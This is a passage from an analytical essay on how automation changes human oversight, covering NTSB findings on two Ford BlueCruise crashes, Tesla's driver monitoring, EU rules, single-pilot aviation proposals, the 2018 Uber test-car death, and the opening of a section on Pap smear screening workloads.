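At 75 mph, a car covers about 168 m in the five seconds that Ford's system lets a driver look away before warning them. The timer resets whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for an hour without a warning, with eyes off the road 96% of the time.

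Ford also did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate drowsiness feature, but it relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it can't work while the car is steering.

### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In San Antonio, a Honda was stopped in the middle lane. The NTSB could not establish why, though the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

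An attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. The road was lit and straight, the Honda was clearly visible for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and a driver further ahead had avoided it by changing lanes.

The Ford's driver had received two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB reconstructed the last five seconds from the camera system's records:

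| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second in total, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (Another passage in the report gives 0.4 seconds as the maximum total, which doesn't fit the one-second figure.) Each glance reset the timer, and the system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

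None of his looks at the screen reached two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for a single glance at an in-car device, but their pattern was a problem. A fraction of a second can be enough to spot an obvious hazard, but mainly for people who expect one. In laboratory experiments that the NTSB cites, people could spot hazards in clips of under half a second when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% did, people who saw the road briefly missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night is much closer to the second situation, and has the same problem with rare signals as Mackworth's volunteers.

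The warning eight seconds before impact is more worrying than the lack of further warnings. The Honda was already in view, and eight seconds is plenty of time to change lanes. The warning evidently made the driver look up, but only long enough to satisfy the timer. He later told Ford, perhaps sincerely, that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

The driver was the only real safeguard against hitting a stopped car. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking remained on, but Ford said it would not expect the sensors to detect one with enough confidence to trigger braking at that speed at night. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

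### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was travelling through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, also in a Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise on. She was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the second car without braking, and both men died.

The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the 0.08 level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, though investigators couldn't tell how recently. A picture taken by the car's camera two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with her eyes open. Her left hand is holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never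 got access to the phone and could not rule out that she was using another app.

The monitoring system recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds, with high confidence. To find out why, investigators seated another driver in the same position in the same model and asked him to look at a phone held above the wheel. The system classified him as looking through the windshield every time. Its camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot capture anything between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

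This case is weaker evidence about monitoring than San Antonio. The driver was drunk and going 27 mph over the limit, so she might well have crashed without any automation. At her speed she had a clear view of the stopped cars for at most about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the limit, and a car just ahead of her may have blocked her view for part of that time before it swerved around them.

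But BlueCruise did make the speeding easy. It works hands-free at up to 80 mph and does not require drivers to turn on Ford's feature for following speed limits. Even with that feature on, she could have set it to exceed the limit by 20 mph and driven through the roadworks at 65.

### The findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB concluded in March 2026 that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, and that Ford's monitoring did not effectively prevent distraction. It asked Ford to:

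- count short distractions over a longer period,
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it,
- warn drivers sooner and more often,
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit speeding.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. It had already recommended a performance standard for driver monitoring systems in 2020, after a driver who had been playing a phone game died in a Tesla. The US still had no such standard six years later.

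At the hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). Ford replied that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol and that it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to Reuters journalist David Shepardson. Ford's point about alcohol is fair for the Philadelphia crash, but it does not account for the San Antonio crash, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. Homendy also said the updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes. NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending at the time.

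Ford has kept expanding BlueCruise. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, reported in December 2026 that it now works hands-free while a pickup is towing. Nobody has a reliable count of the crashes, so the billion miles can't be used to calculate a reliable crash rate. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called.

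From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the national total. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, but Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. The gap therefore partly reflects how well each company finds out about crashes.

Crash investigations also miss the cases where monitoring worked. If a chime makes a driver look up and brake in time, the NTSB never hears of it. So the two crashes show how monitoring can fail, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

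### Tesla's recall and the texting statement

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads, to better ensure that drivers pay attention when using Autopilot, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) recounts. The repair was a wireless software update.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The agency suggested that it probably had not, because it was still receiving reports of crashes linked to Autopilot, according to NBC News' *Federal regulator finds Tesla Autopilot has 'critical safety gap'*. Those reports are weak evidence on their own, since some of the 2 million cars would still crash even if the update had halved the rate.

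By late 2025, Tesla was talking about loosening enforcement. At its shareholder meeting in November, Musk called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road". He said Tesla would look at its safety statistics and then, within a month or two, essentially allow texting. In December he said the latest software already permitted it in some traffic, despite the state bans. Rogelberg reported that the Model Y manual still told owners not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

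Those safety statistics could not show that texting is safe, because they came from drivers who got warnings when they looked away. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the IIHS, told Rogelberg that existing safety assessments no longer apply once the driver's role changes. Texting would reduce the share of the car's failures that drivers catch, and data collected under stricter enforcement cannot be used to estimate by how much.

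The statistics are also in dispute. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that cited a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind Tesla's claim that Full Self-Driving (FSD) is far safer than human driving "weak and misleading".

However, Musk's words alone don't show how far the cars have loosened enforcement. Somebody would have to test how long a driver can hold a phone before a warning appears in both the old and new software. Accounts also differ on whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. Claims Journal reports that Tesla has said both Autopilot and FSD require it, while Rogelberg describes FSD as not requiring it.

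### The sleeping drivers

An NBC News investigation found the 43 videos of Tesla drivers apparently sleeping or otherwise distracted, 17 of them posted in 2026. One owner told the broadcaster that he sleeps while FSD is running: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Popa reports that others fool the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. These owners are taking the risk deliberately, and better alerts won't help if the driver has fooled the camera.

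Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi, who raised the videos with the Transportation Secretary, also objected to a prompt that encourages drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". A drowsy driver should stop and rest, and the prompt offers a reason to keep driving, although the driver may well be safer over the next mile if the car stays in its lane by itself.

NHTSA's larger investigations of FSD mostly concern the car's own mistakes. The agency opened one in October 2025, covering 2.9 million cars, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights (AP, *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes*, 2025). In March 2026, it escalated another, covering 3.2 million cars, over concerns that FSD may not detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it. A Level 2 driver is supposed to catch such failures, so they matter more if the driver is texting or asleep.

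As of September 2026, Claims Journal reported no outcome from either investigation. Two months later, Hill and Parkinson identified further deaths in federal crash reports (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026), but redactions limit what the public can learn from those reports.

### Why videos cannot give a rate

Nobody knows what share of such naps is filmed and posted, so the 43 videos could represent a rare stunt or a common habit. If the share is one in 100, there have been about 4,300 naps, but if it is one in 100,000, there have been 4.3 million.

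Some of the videos may not show sleep. The maker of one viral clip replied to a commenter that "my eyes are open in this video", according to InsideEVs. Another video shows a woman nodding off in a Model X, but Carscoops could not tell whether the car was running FSD or Autopilot. Seventeen videos in 2026 also do not prove that sleeping is becoming more common, since more people may own the software or think of filming.

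Videos of sleeping drivers also don't allow a fair comparison with ordinary cars. People fall asleep in those too, but they soon leave their lane, so there is little time to film them. Automation therefore makes sleeping drivers easier to film, whether or not it makes them more common.

A useful rate would be something like minutes asleep per 1,000 hours of driving, measured separately with FSD on and off, from a random sample of cabin camera footage. A count of warnings would not work, because it falls when the manufacturer makes the monitoring more lenient, even if drivers sleep just as much.

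### Owners who treat the car as self-driving

In 2024, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli of the IIHS surveyed owners of cars with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. According to the NTSB's summary, the share who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. Owners of all three were more likely to do non-driving activities while using the system than while driving without it, and believed these activities were safer with the system on. Those who were more comfortable treating the car as self-driving also reported doing more of these activities.

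All of these owners had the same duty to watch, so the difference between 12% and 52% cannot come from the level of automation. It may come from the design and marketing of the systems, or from differences between the buyers, since people who want a self-driving car will choose the brand that seems closest to one. The survey also relies on self-reports, and some owners may have been reluctant to admit to reading at the wheel.

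Looking at a phone while driving is unsafe even with the system on, because the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle. Owners who think it is safer to do other things with the system on than with it off may still be right, since the car at least stays in its lane.

### Keeping the driver's hands in the task

Monitoring is meant to detect drivers who have stopped paying attention. Carmakers can also design the car to give drivers less opportunity to become inattentive. In many Level 2 systems, the car keeps itself centered in the lane, and a driver who wants to adjust its path has to overcome some resistance in the wheel. With shared steering, a light touch is enough to adjust the path, so the driver and the system steer together.

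Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura found in 2024 that shared steering made the car keep to its lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged, according to the NTSB. Drivers seem to stay engaged partly because they can feel the imprecision, which discourages them from leaving everything to the car. A driver who is already making small corrections also doesn't have to switch from watching to acting when something goes wrong.

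This fits Bainbridge's argument that people stay competent at a task by doing it, and the month-long field studies, in which the Volvo drivers with newer lane-centring were highly distracted from the start. But shared steering only works when drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it is incompatible with the hands-free driving that Ford and BMW are selling. BlueCruise let drivers make small corrections, but the San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver seems only to have been resting her forearms on it.

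Carmakers have little commercial reason to choose this design. On a test drive, a system that wanders slightly will seem worse than one that doesn't, even if its owner is a safer driver a year later.

### Europe's stricter rules

Since July 2026, every new car in the European Union must have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024, and it covers manual driving as well as Level 2. Euro NCAP, an organisation that rates the safety of new cars, asks for more than a basic warning before it gives a top rating. The NTSB compares its criteria with the system in the two Fords:

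| Behaviour | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's criteria for a top rating |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

These criteria might have changed the outcome in San Antonio. With a three-second limit, the driver's last warning would have come 10 to 13 seconds before impact instead of 8, at about the time the Honda came into view. But the limit would not have triggered another warning in the last five seconds, because none of his looks at the screen in that time lasted three seconds. The ten-second total might have triggered one, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds just after the last warning, a moment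 the car did not record in detail.

The stricter criteria can be gamed as well. If a two-second look at the road resets the running total, a driver could look away four times for just under 2.5 seconds each, with three 0.2-second glances at the road in between, and then watch the road for two seconds. That driver would have their eyes off the road 79% of the time without getting a warning, though few people would time their glances so carefully.

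The EU also allows Level 2 systems that do much more than lane-keeping. In April 2026, the Dutch regulator approved FSD (Supervised) under UN Regulation 171, the international rule for such driver assistance. According to Popa, the process took 18 months and involved 1.6 million km of driving in Europe and more than 400 requirements. Drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch the system on. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests.

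A quiz ensures that drivers have seen the rules at least once. It is less likely to help with overconfidence that builds up over months. The driver in the San Antonio crash had owned his car since it was new, and the NTSB did not think that unfamiliarity with the system had contributed to the crash. The Dutch assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how the regulator tested the cabin camera on drivers who are wearing sunglasses or asleep.

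### Can monitoring keep the duty alive?

Monitoring changes what drivers do. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study responded to reminders sooner as the weeks went by, and the San Antonio driver looked up when the chime sounded. But they were responding to what the car measured, which was force on the wheel in the Teslas and a 0.2-second glance in the San Antonio car. Replacing wheel sensors with cameras and counting short glances are both improvements, because better measurement makes it harder to stop the reminders without watching the road.

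However, even a perfect gaze tracker would not measure oversight. The NTSB points to research by Victor and colleagues in which drivers saw a hazard ahead but expected the automation to deal with it. Their eyes were where the rule required, and a camera would have classified them as attentive. Looking at the road for longer does not help a driver who thinks the car will brake. It would help that driver more to know that the cruise control does not respond to stationary cars when traveling above 65 mph, or to have a car that slows down when its sensors become unreliable.

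The NTSB bases its case for stricter monitoring on crash investigations and studies of driver behaviour, not on a comparison of crash rates between cars with strict and lax systems. That comparison would be difficult because manufacturers with strict monitoring may also have better brakes or more cautious customers. Ratings are a poor substitute for crash data. Both the IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals.

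Europe's deadline offers a better test. Some models already on sale before 2024 will have gained distraction warnings only in 2026, with few other changes. Researchers could compare crashes involving the last cars built without the warnings to crashes involving the first cars built with them, over the same months and on the same roads. If the warnings work, the difference should be largest for crashes in which the driver didn't brake.

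Since July 2024, the EU has also required all new passenger cars to record what their safety systems were doing in the 30 seconds before a crash. Those records could help show which remedy is worth pursuing. Shorter timers might help if most drivers who crash had no warning, but the timer is not the main problem if most were warned and looked up, as in San Antonio.

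## Removing the second person: airline pilots and test drivers

Before cars had cameras to monitor drivers, the usual protection against one person's lapses was a second person in the next seat. Airliners still carry two pilots, and companies testing self-driving cars have often sent out two operators. The second person can catch the first one's mistakes, take over if the first falls ill, and help them stay awake by talking. But employers have to pay both people, so when a machine does more of the work, they have a reason to ask whether they still need two.

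### How much a second watcher adds

Suppose two people each miss 10% of errors, and it is enough for one of them to notice. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors. But two pilots in one cockpit share the same instruments, the same early start and often the same mistaken idea of what is going on, so they tend to miss the same things. If each misses a share *p* and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*:

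errors both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With a correlation of 0.3, that is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%.

| Correlation between their misses | Errors both miss | Errors one person alone misses | Increase if one person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 10% | 2.7 times |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 10% | None |

If the correlation between two people's misses is 0.3, the second person misses 37% of the errors that get past the first, instead of the 10% expected if their misses were independent. A machine that replaces the second person has to catch 63% of those errors to do as well.

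Working with a second person can also make people careless. If two people each leave some of the checking to the other and so miss 20% instead of 10%, then at the same correlation they jointly miss 8.8%, barely better than the 10% that one careful person misses. In October 2009, a Northwest Airlines flight overshot Minneapolis by more than 100 miles because both pilots were busy with their laptops, the NTSB found.

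The formula covers only the errors people notice. It leaves out illness, where the second person matters most because a pilot who has collapsed cannot catch any errors.

### The flight engineer

Many early jet airliners, such as the Boeing 707 and 727, had a crew of three. The flight engineer managed the fuel, electrics, hydraulics and cabin pressure from a panel behind the pilots. Smaller jets such as the DC-9 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s, and by 1980 the manufacturers wanted two-pilot crews on larger new aircraft too. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union, objected and threatened a nationwide stoppage. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size to settle the dispute.

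The task force reviewed how the FAA had certified the DC-9-80, then the newest two-pilot jet, and compared the accident records of jets with two and three crew members. It concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. The new designs ran most of the flight engineer's systems automatically and put the warnings in front of the pilots. Most of the flight engineer's work had therefore been eliminated before the position was removed, and the two pilots could still check each other.

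A third person in the cockpit had not always helped. In 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem, and ten people died. The NTSB found that the captain had failed to respond to the other crew members' warnings about fuel.

The later accident record is reassuring. In Boeing's annual summaries of jet accidents, the two-pilot 757 and 767 have had fewer fatal crashes per departure than the 727, which had a cockpit crew of three. The two-pilot 747-400 has also had a lower rate than the older 747s, which carried a flight engineer.

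But these comparisons can't isolate the effect of crew size. The newer aircraft also had better engines, navigation and terrain warnings. After accidents like the one near Portland, airlines began to train crews to speak up and captains to listen, and that training spread as flight engineers were disappearing. The Airbus A310, a two-pilot aircraft of the same generation, has a worse record than the 727, which suggests that who flies an aircraft and where can matter more than how many people are in the cockpit. The record can show little more than that any harm from removing the engineer was too small to stand out against the other improvements.

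### An autopilot in place of the second pilot

On small US charter and commuter flights, the rules normally require a second pilot when passengers are aboard and the flight is under instrument flight rules, which pilots use in cloud and poor visibility. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 135.105, lets an autopilot take that pilot's place if:

- the aircraft has no more than nine passenger seats, and no other rule requires two pilots;
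- the autopilot works and can control the aircraft about all three axes (pitch, roll and yaw);
- the operator has shown the FAA that it can fly safely this way, and the FAA has authorised it in writing, with any limits it thinks necessary;
- on commuter flights, the captain has at least 100 hours in command of that make and model.

A companion rule requires the pilot to take a yearly test of the remaining duty. Without a second pilot, they must show that they can fly on instruments and handle the radio both with and without the autopilot. With it on, they must do as well as they would if a second pilot were handling the radio. Level 3 drivers in Germany don't have to take such a test.

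An autopilot can fly the aircraft while the pilot is busy, but it can't detect that the pilot has misheard an instruction, and an ordinary one won't land the aircraft if the pilot collapses. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US figures from an FAA circular that suggest how much a second pilot matters when one is incapacitated. From 1980 to 1989, pilots on charter and other on-demand flights became incapacitated 32 times, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

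This contrast does not test the autopilot rule, because the figures don't separate lone pilots who had an approved autopilot from those who did not. Accident records are also more likely to include a lone pilot's illness if it ended in a crash. Incapacity is only one cause of accidents, so a full comparison would need the overall accident rates of similar aircraft on similar routes with one pilot and with two. Some small aircraft can now do part of what an ordinary autopilot does not, by landing themselves after a passenger presses a button.

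### Single-pilot exemptions for Citation jets

The FAA has also allowed one pilot to fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two. It granted the first exemption in 1984, according to the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). Some closely related Citations could already fly with one pilot if they had extra equipment, and the agency reasoned that no data specifically showed these jets were less safe than the two-pilot versions. It also expected the exemption to produce data to help it decide whether to change the general rule.

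In September 2026, the FAA announced that it would end the exemptions, citing safety concerns and "widespread non-compliance" with their conditions. Two industry groups asked the agency to release the data behind the decision (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). FAA head Bryan Bedford acknowledged that the decision looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data (AIN, 2026, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*). He was open to considering a new route to single-pilot approval with more training and aircraft modifications (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

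The FAA relaxed the rule assuming operators would meet its conditions, so their non-compliance resembles oversight erosion. That does not show that lone pilots crashed more often. But an agency that relaxes a rule partly to collect evidence should decide in advance what evidence would make it end the relaxation, and should publish the results much sooner than 42 years later.

### One pilot awake in cruise

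On long flights, airlines carry one or two extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed carrying fewer. Two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but for long periods in cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether it could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results.

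The researchers broke flying into scenarios, such as an engine failure, a sick passenger or a storm ahead, and compared how a crew of two and a single pilot would handle each. They drew on earlier studies, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

Today's rules already allow one pilot to be effectively alone, since the other may take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the seat, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The proposal would extend the time alone to about two and a half hours, including the waking-up period. It is therefore fair to compare the proposal with a crew that sometimes naps rather than with two pilots who are always alert.

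**Incapacity.** In the survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacity in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, a figure that probably includes severe tiredness. In an old simulation experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague feigning subtle incapacity. No available instrument detects every kind of incapacity as well as a colleague can. If cabin crew checked every 15 minutes, they would find an incapacitated pilot an average of seven and a half minutes after the incapacity began, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

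A delay of some minutes may do no harm while the autopilot holds the aircraft level, but it matters if something else goes wrong at the same time. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask. Needing the toilet could also incapacitate the lone pilot for a while, since healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between toilet breaks.

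**Fatigue.** In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) put five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator at six in the morning, after about three and a half hours' sleep. Four of the five pilots who flew alone reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly nodded off. One became less tired once the other pilot was back on duty, which he attributed partly to no longer being alone.

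That is only weak evidence that having company keeps people alert. The experiment had no crews flying the same route with both pilots on duty, so the fatigue may have come from the early start and the hours at the controls. The researchers had also banned coffee and food, which the pilots said they would normally have used to stay awake.

**Sleep inertia.** The same experiment tested whether a pilot who had just woken up could help with an engine fire. In three crews the resting pilot had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started, and in the other two for about an hour. Both groups pressed the fire button after about a minute. The crews with newly woken pilots took longer to clear the warning completely (an average of 6.1 minutes, against 2.3), but one slow crew accounted for much of the gap, and that step is not urgent. One resting pilot did not feel fit to act, so the captain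 did both jobs.

Earlier studies have found grogginess lasting up to 35 minutes after waking. But in their review of sleep inertia, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon say that applying such findings to pilots' performance is hypothetical until there are more studies in realistic conditions.

**Lost cross-checks.** In Niedermeier and Buch's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (2025), nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator, one with a passenger whose illness got worse and one with two hydraulic failures. The first officer began each scenario alone and could call the captain back. After the call, the captain had to stay out of all decisions for 15 minutes to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

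Under the procedure, a lone first officer must either decide without the captain's check or wait and decide late. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted without waiting for the captain, and four of those eight choices changed once the captain was back on duty. One first officer had chosen Lisbon despite a strong tailwind on the only available runway direction, and recognised the mistake only when the two pilots reviewed the situation together. Another waited, and flew on towards Iceland with failing hydraulics while the alternatives in Britain fell further behind.

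The captains also found the rule hard to follow, and in 11 of the 18 runs they started helping before the 15 minutes were up. They had spent their "rest" in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they were wide awake and had little reason to wait. A captain who had just woken up might be more cautious, or might overestimate how well they could perform, as Zon and Roelen note people tend to do after waking. Either way, a safety case shouldn't assume that an experienced captain will wait 15 minutes before helping in an emergency.

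### Failing to show equivalence

Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this conclusion, but only for current cockpits and within the limits of the research. The agency will now concentrate on advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. It might reopen the question for a future "smart cockpit", but only after the technology has proved its benefit in normal two-pilot flights.

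The conclusion does not mean that having one pilot in cruise is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned systems, so nobody could assess whether those systems would fill the gaps. The experiments were also too small to settle the matter either way. Showing that two arrangements are equally safe takes far more data than showing that one has problems. Even if all nine A350 crews had flown a scenario perfectly, the true share of crews that make a serious mistake in it could have been as high as 28%, at the 95% confidence level.

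The study identified functions that nothing yet replaces, such as a colleague's ability to notice odd behaviour or question a decision. These gaps are a stronger reason for caution than missing data alone.

### What the two sides want

According to Zon and Roelen, manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise, if airlines add new systems, procedures and training. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck summarise a 2022 Airbus presentation that listed aims such as detecting drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break, but gave no details of how to achieve them. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and pilots' associations joined the project's consultation group (Ferraiuolo, 2025, *Final report on stakeholder engagement*).

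The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, argues that the real purpose is to stretch the legal limits on flight time, and that the industry's next step would be a single pilot for the whole flight. The International Transport Workers' Federation calls any cut in cockpit crew "cost-cutting sold as innovation" on its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*. Both sides have money at stake, since airlines would save on salaries and pilots would lose jobs.

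The flight-time limits are central to this dispute. Zon and Roelen assumed the limits would stay the same and expected no economic benefit in that case. If so, airlines would have little reason to adopt the idea. If regulators extended the limits, airlines could save money, but pilots would work longer days and depend on sleep that an emergency might interrupt.

Manufacturers and unions could both cite a survey that the European Cockpit Association published in October 2026. Nearly 77% of the pilots who responded had experienced "microsleeps" in the cockpit in the previous four weeks, according to *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026). *Survey* (Daleo, 2026) puts the number of pilots at about 7,200. A manufacturer could argue that planned sleep in a bunk is better than accidental sleep at the controls. A union could reply that when a pilot nods off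 today, somebody else is usually awake. The survey doesn't show which argument is stronger, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond.

Rules still require two pilots on large airliners. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is preparing specific requirements for AI in aviation, including cockpit systems.

### Uber's test drivers

Uber first tested its self-driving cars with two employees in each. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat beside them and recorded what the system did. In late 2017 Uber cut this to one. The remaining operator could log events on a tablet, so in theory the second employee was no longer needed, much like the flight engineer.

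On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report describes how both the car and its supervisor failed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. When it predicted an imminent crash, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was programmed to wait a second before braking in case of a false alarm.

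The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had spent about a third of the trip looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. A television programme was streaming on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. The NTSB found that the tablet had simplified the operator's task, but that removing the second person had increased the demands on the remaining operator and taken away a safeguard against complacency. It also criticised Arizona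 for insufficient oversight of the tests.

Nobody can know whether a second employee would have prevented the crash. Their official job was to record data, and they might have been looking at a laptop. But few people would watch a television programme at the wheel with a colleague beside them, so the second person probably protected against distraction, even though that wasn't a formal duty. After removing the role, Uber relied on the lone operator to stay alert, and nobody was checking whether they did.

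Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking for times when Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that this system would have avoided a collision in 17. After the crash, Uber returned to two employees per car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking active and added real-time monitoring of its operators.

In 2019, prosecutors said they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had said that she was listening to the programme, not watching it, and was looking at work messages. Vasquez alone was thus held criminally responsible for the remaining duty, although the NTSB had found that her employer had made it harder to perform.

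### Who had to prove safety, and when

| Change | Who had to make the case for it | When | What replaced the lost person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | Manufacturers and the FAA, before a presidential task force | Before most of the new aircraft entered service | Automatic systems, with two pilots still checking each other |
| Second pilot on small commercial flights | Each operator, to the FAA | Before approval | An autopilot and a yearly test of the lone pilot |
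| Second pilot on some Citations | Cessna at first, but the FAA cited a lack of evidence of harm | Before approval, with data to follow | Training and other conditions, with widespread non-compliance |
| Second pilot in cruise | Manufacturers, to EASA | Before any change, and without success so far | Monitoring and automation that do not yet match a colleague |
| Second test operator at Uber | Nobody outside the company | After a death | A tablet, and cameras that supervisors rarely used |

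Because the evidence is nearly always thin, the decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. The second person stays if supporters of the change must prove it safe, but can be removed if critics must prove it dangerous. Either approach can go wrong. Requiring strict proof of equivalence might have kept flight engineers in cockpits for years after they had stopped making flights safer, while the lack of any outside check let Uber discover the risk through a fatal crash.

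EASA's plan to try the new technology with two pilots still aboard could provide better evidence. Researchers could count how many of one pilot's missed errors the machine catches and how many only the other pilot catches, which is the comparison needed to interpret the 63% in the earlier example. But a pilot may watch the instruments more closely with a colleague in the next seat than alone at four in the morning, so even good results from two-pilot flights would need to be followed by a cautious trial with one pilot.

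## Letting one person check more: automated Pap smear screening

An employer can also keep human checks but use fewer people, by giving each person more to check. Federal rules limit how much American laboratories can give each person who screens Pap smears.

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. Laboratory staff called cytotechnologists search it under a microscope for cells that could turn into cancer. In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed because laboratories had wrongly passed their Pap smears as normal. Some of the laboratories had cytotechnologists screening about 200 slides a day or more, according to Birdsong's *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (2012). A pathologist recalls in Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010) that some paid them by the case.

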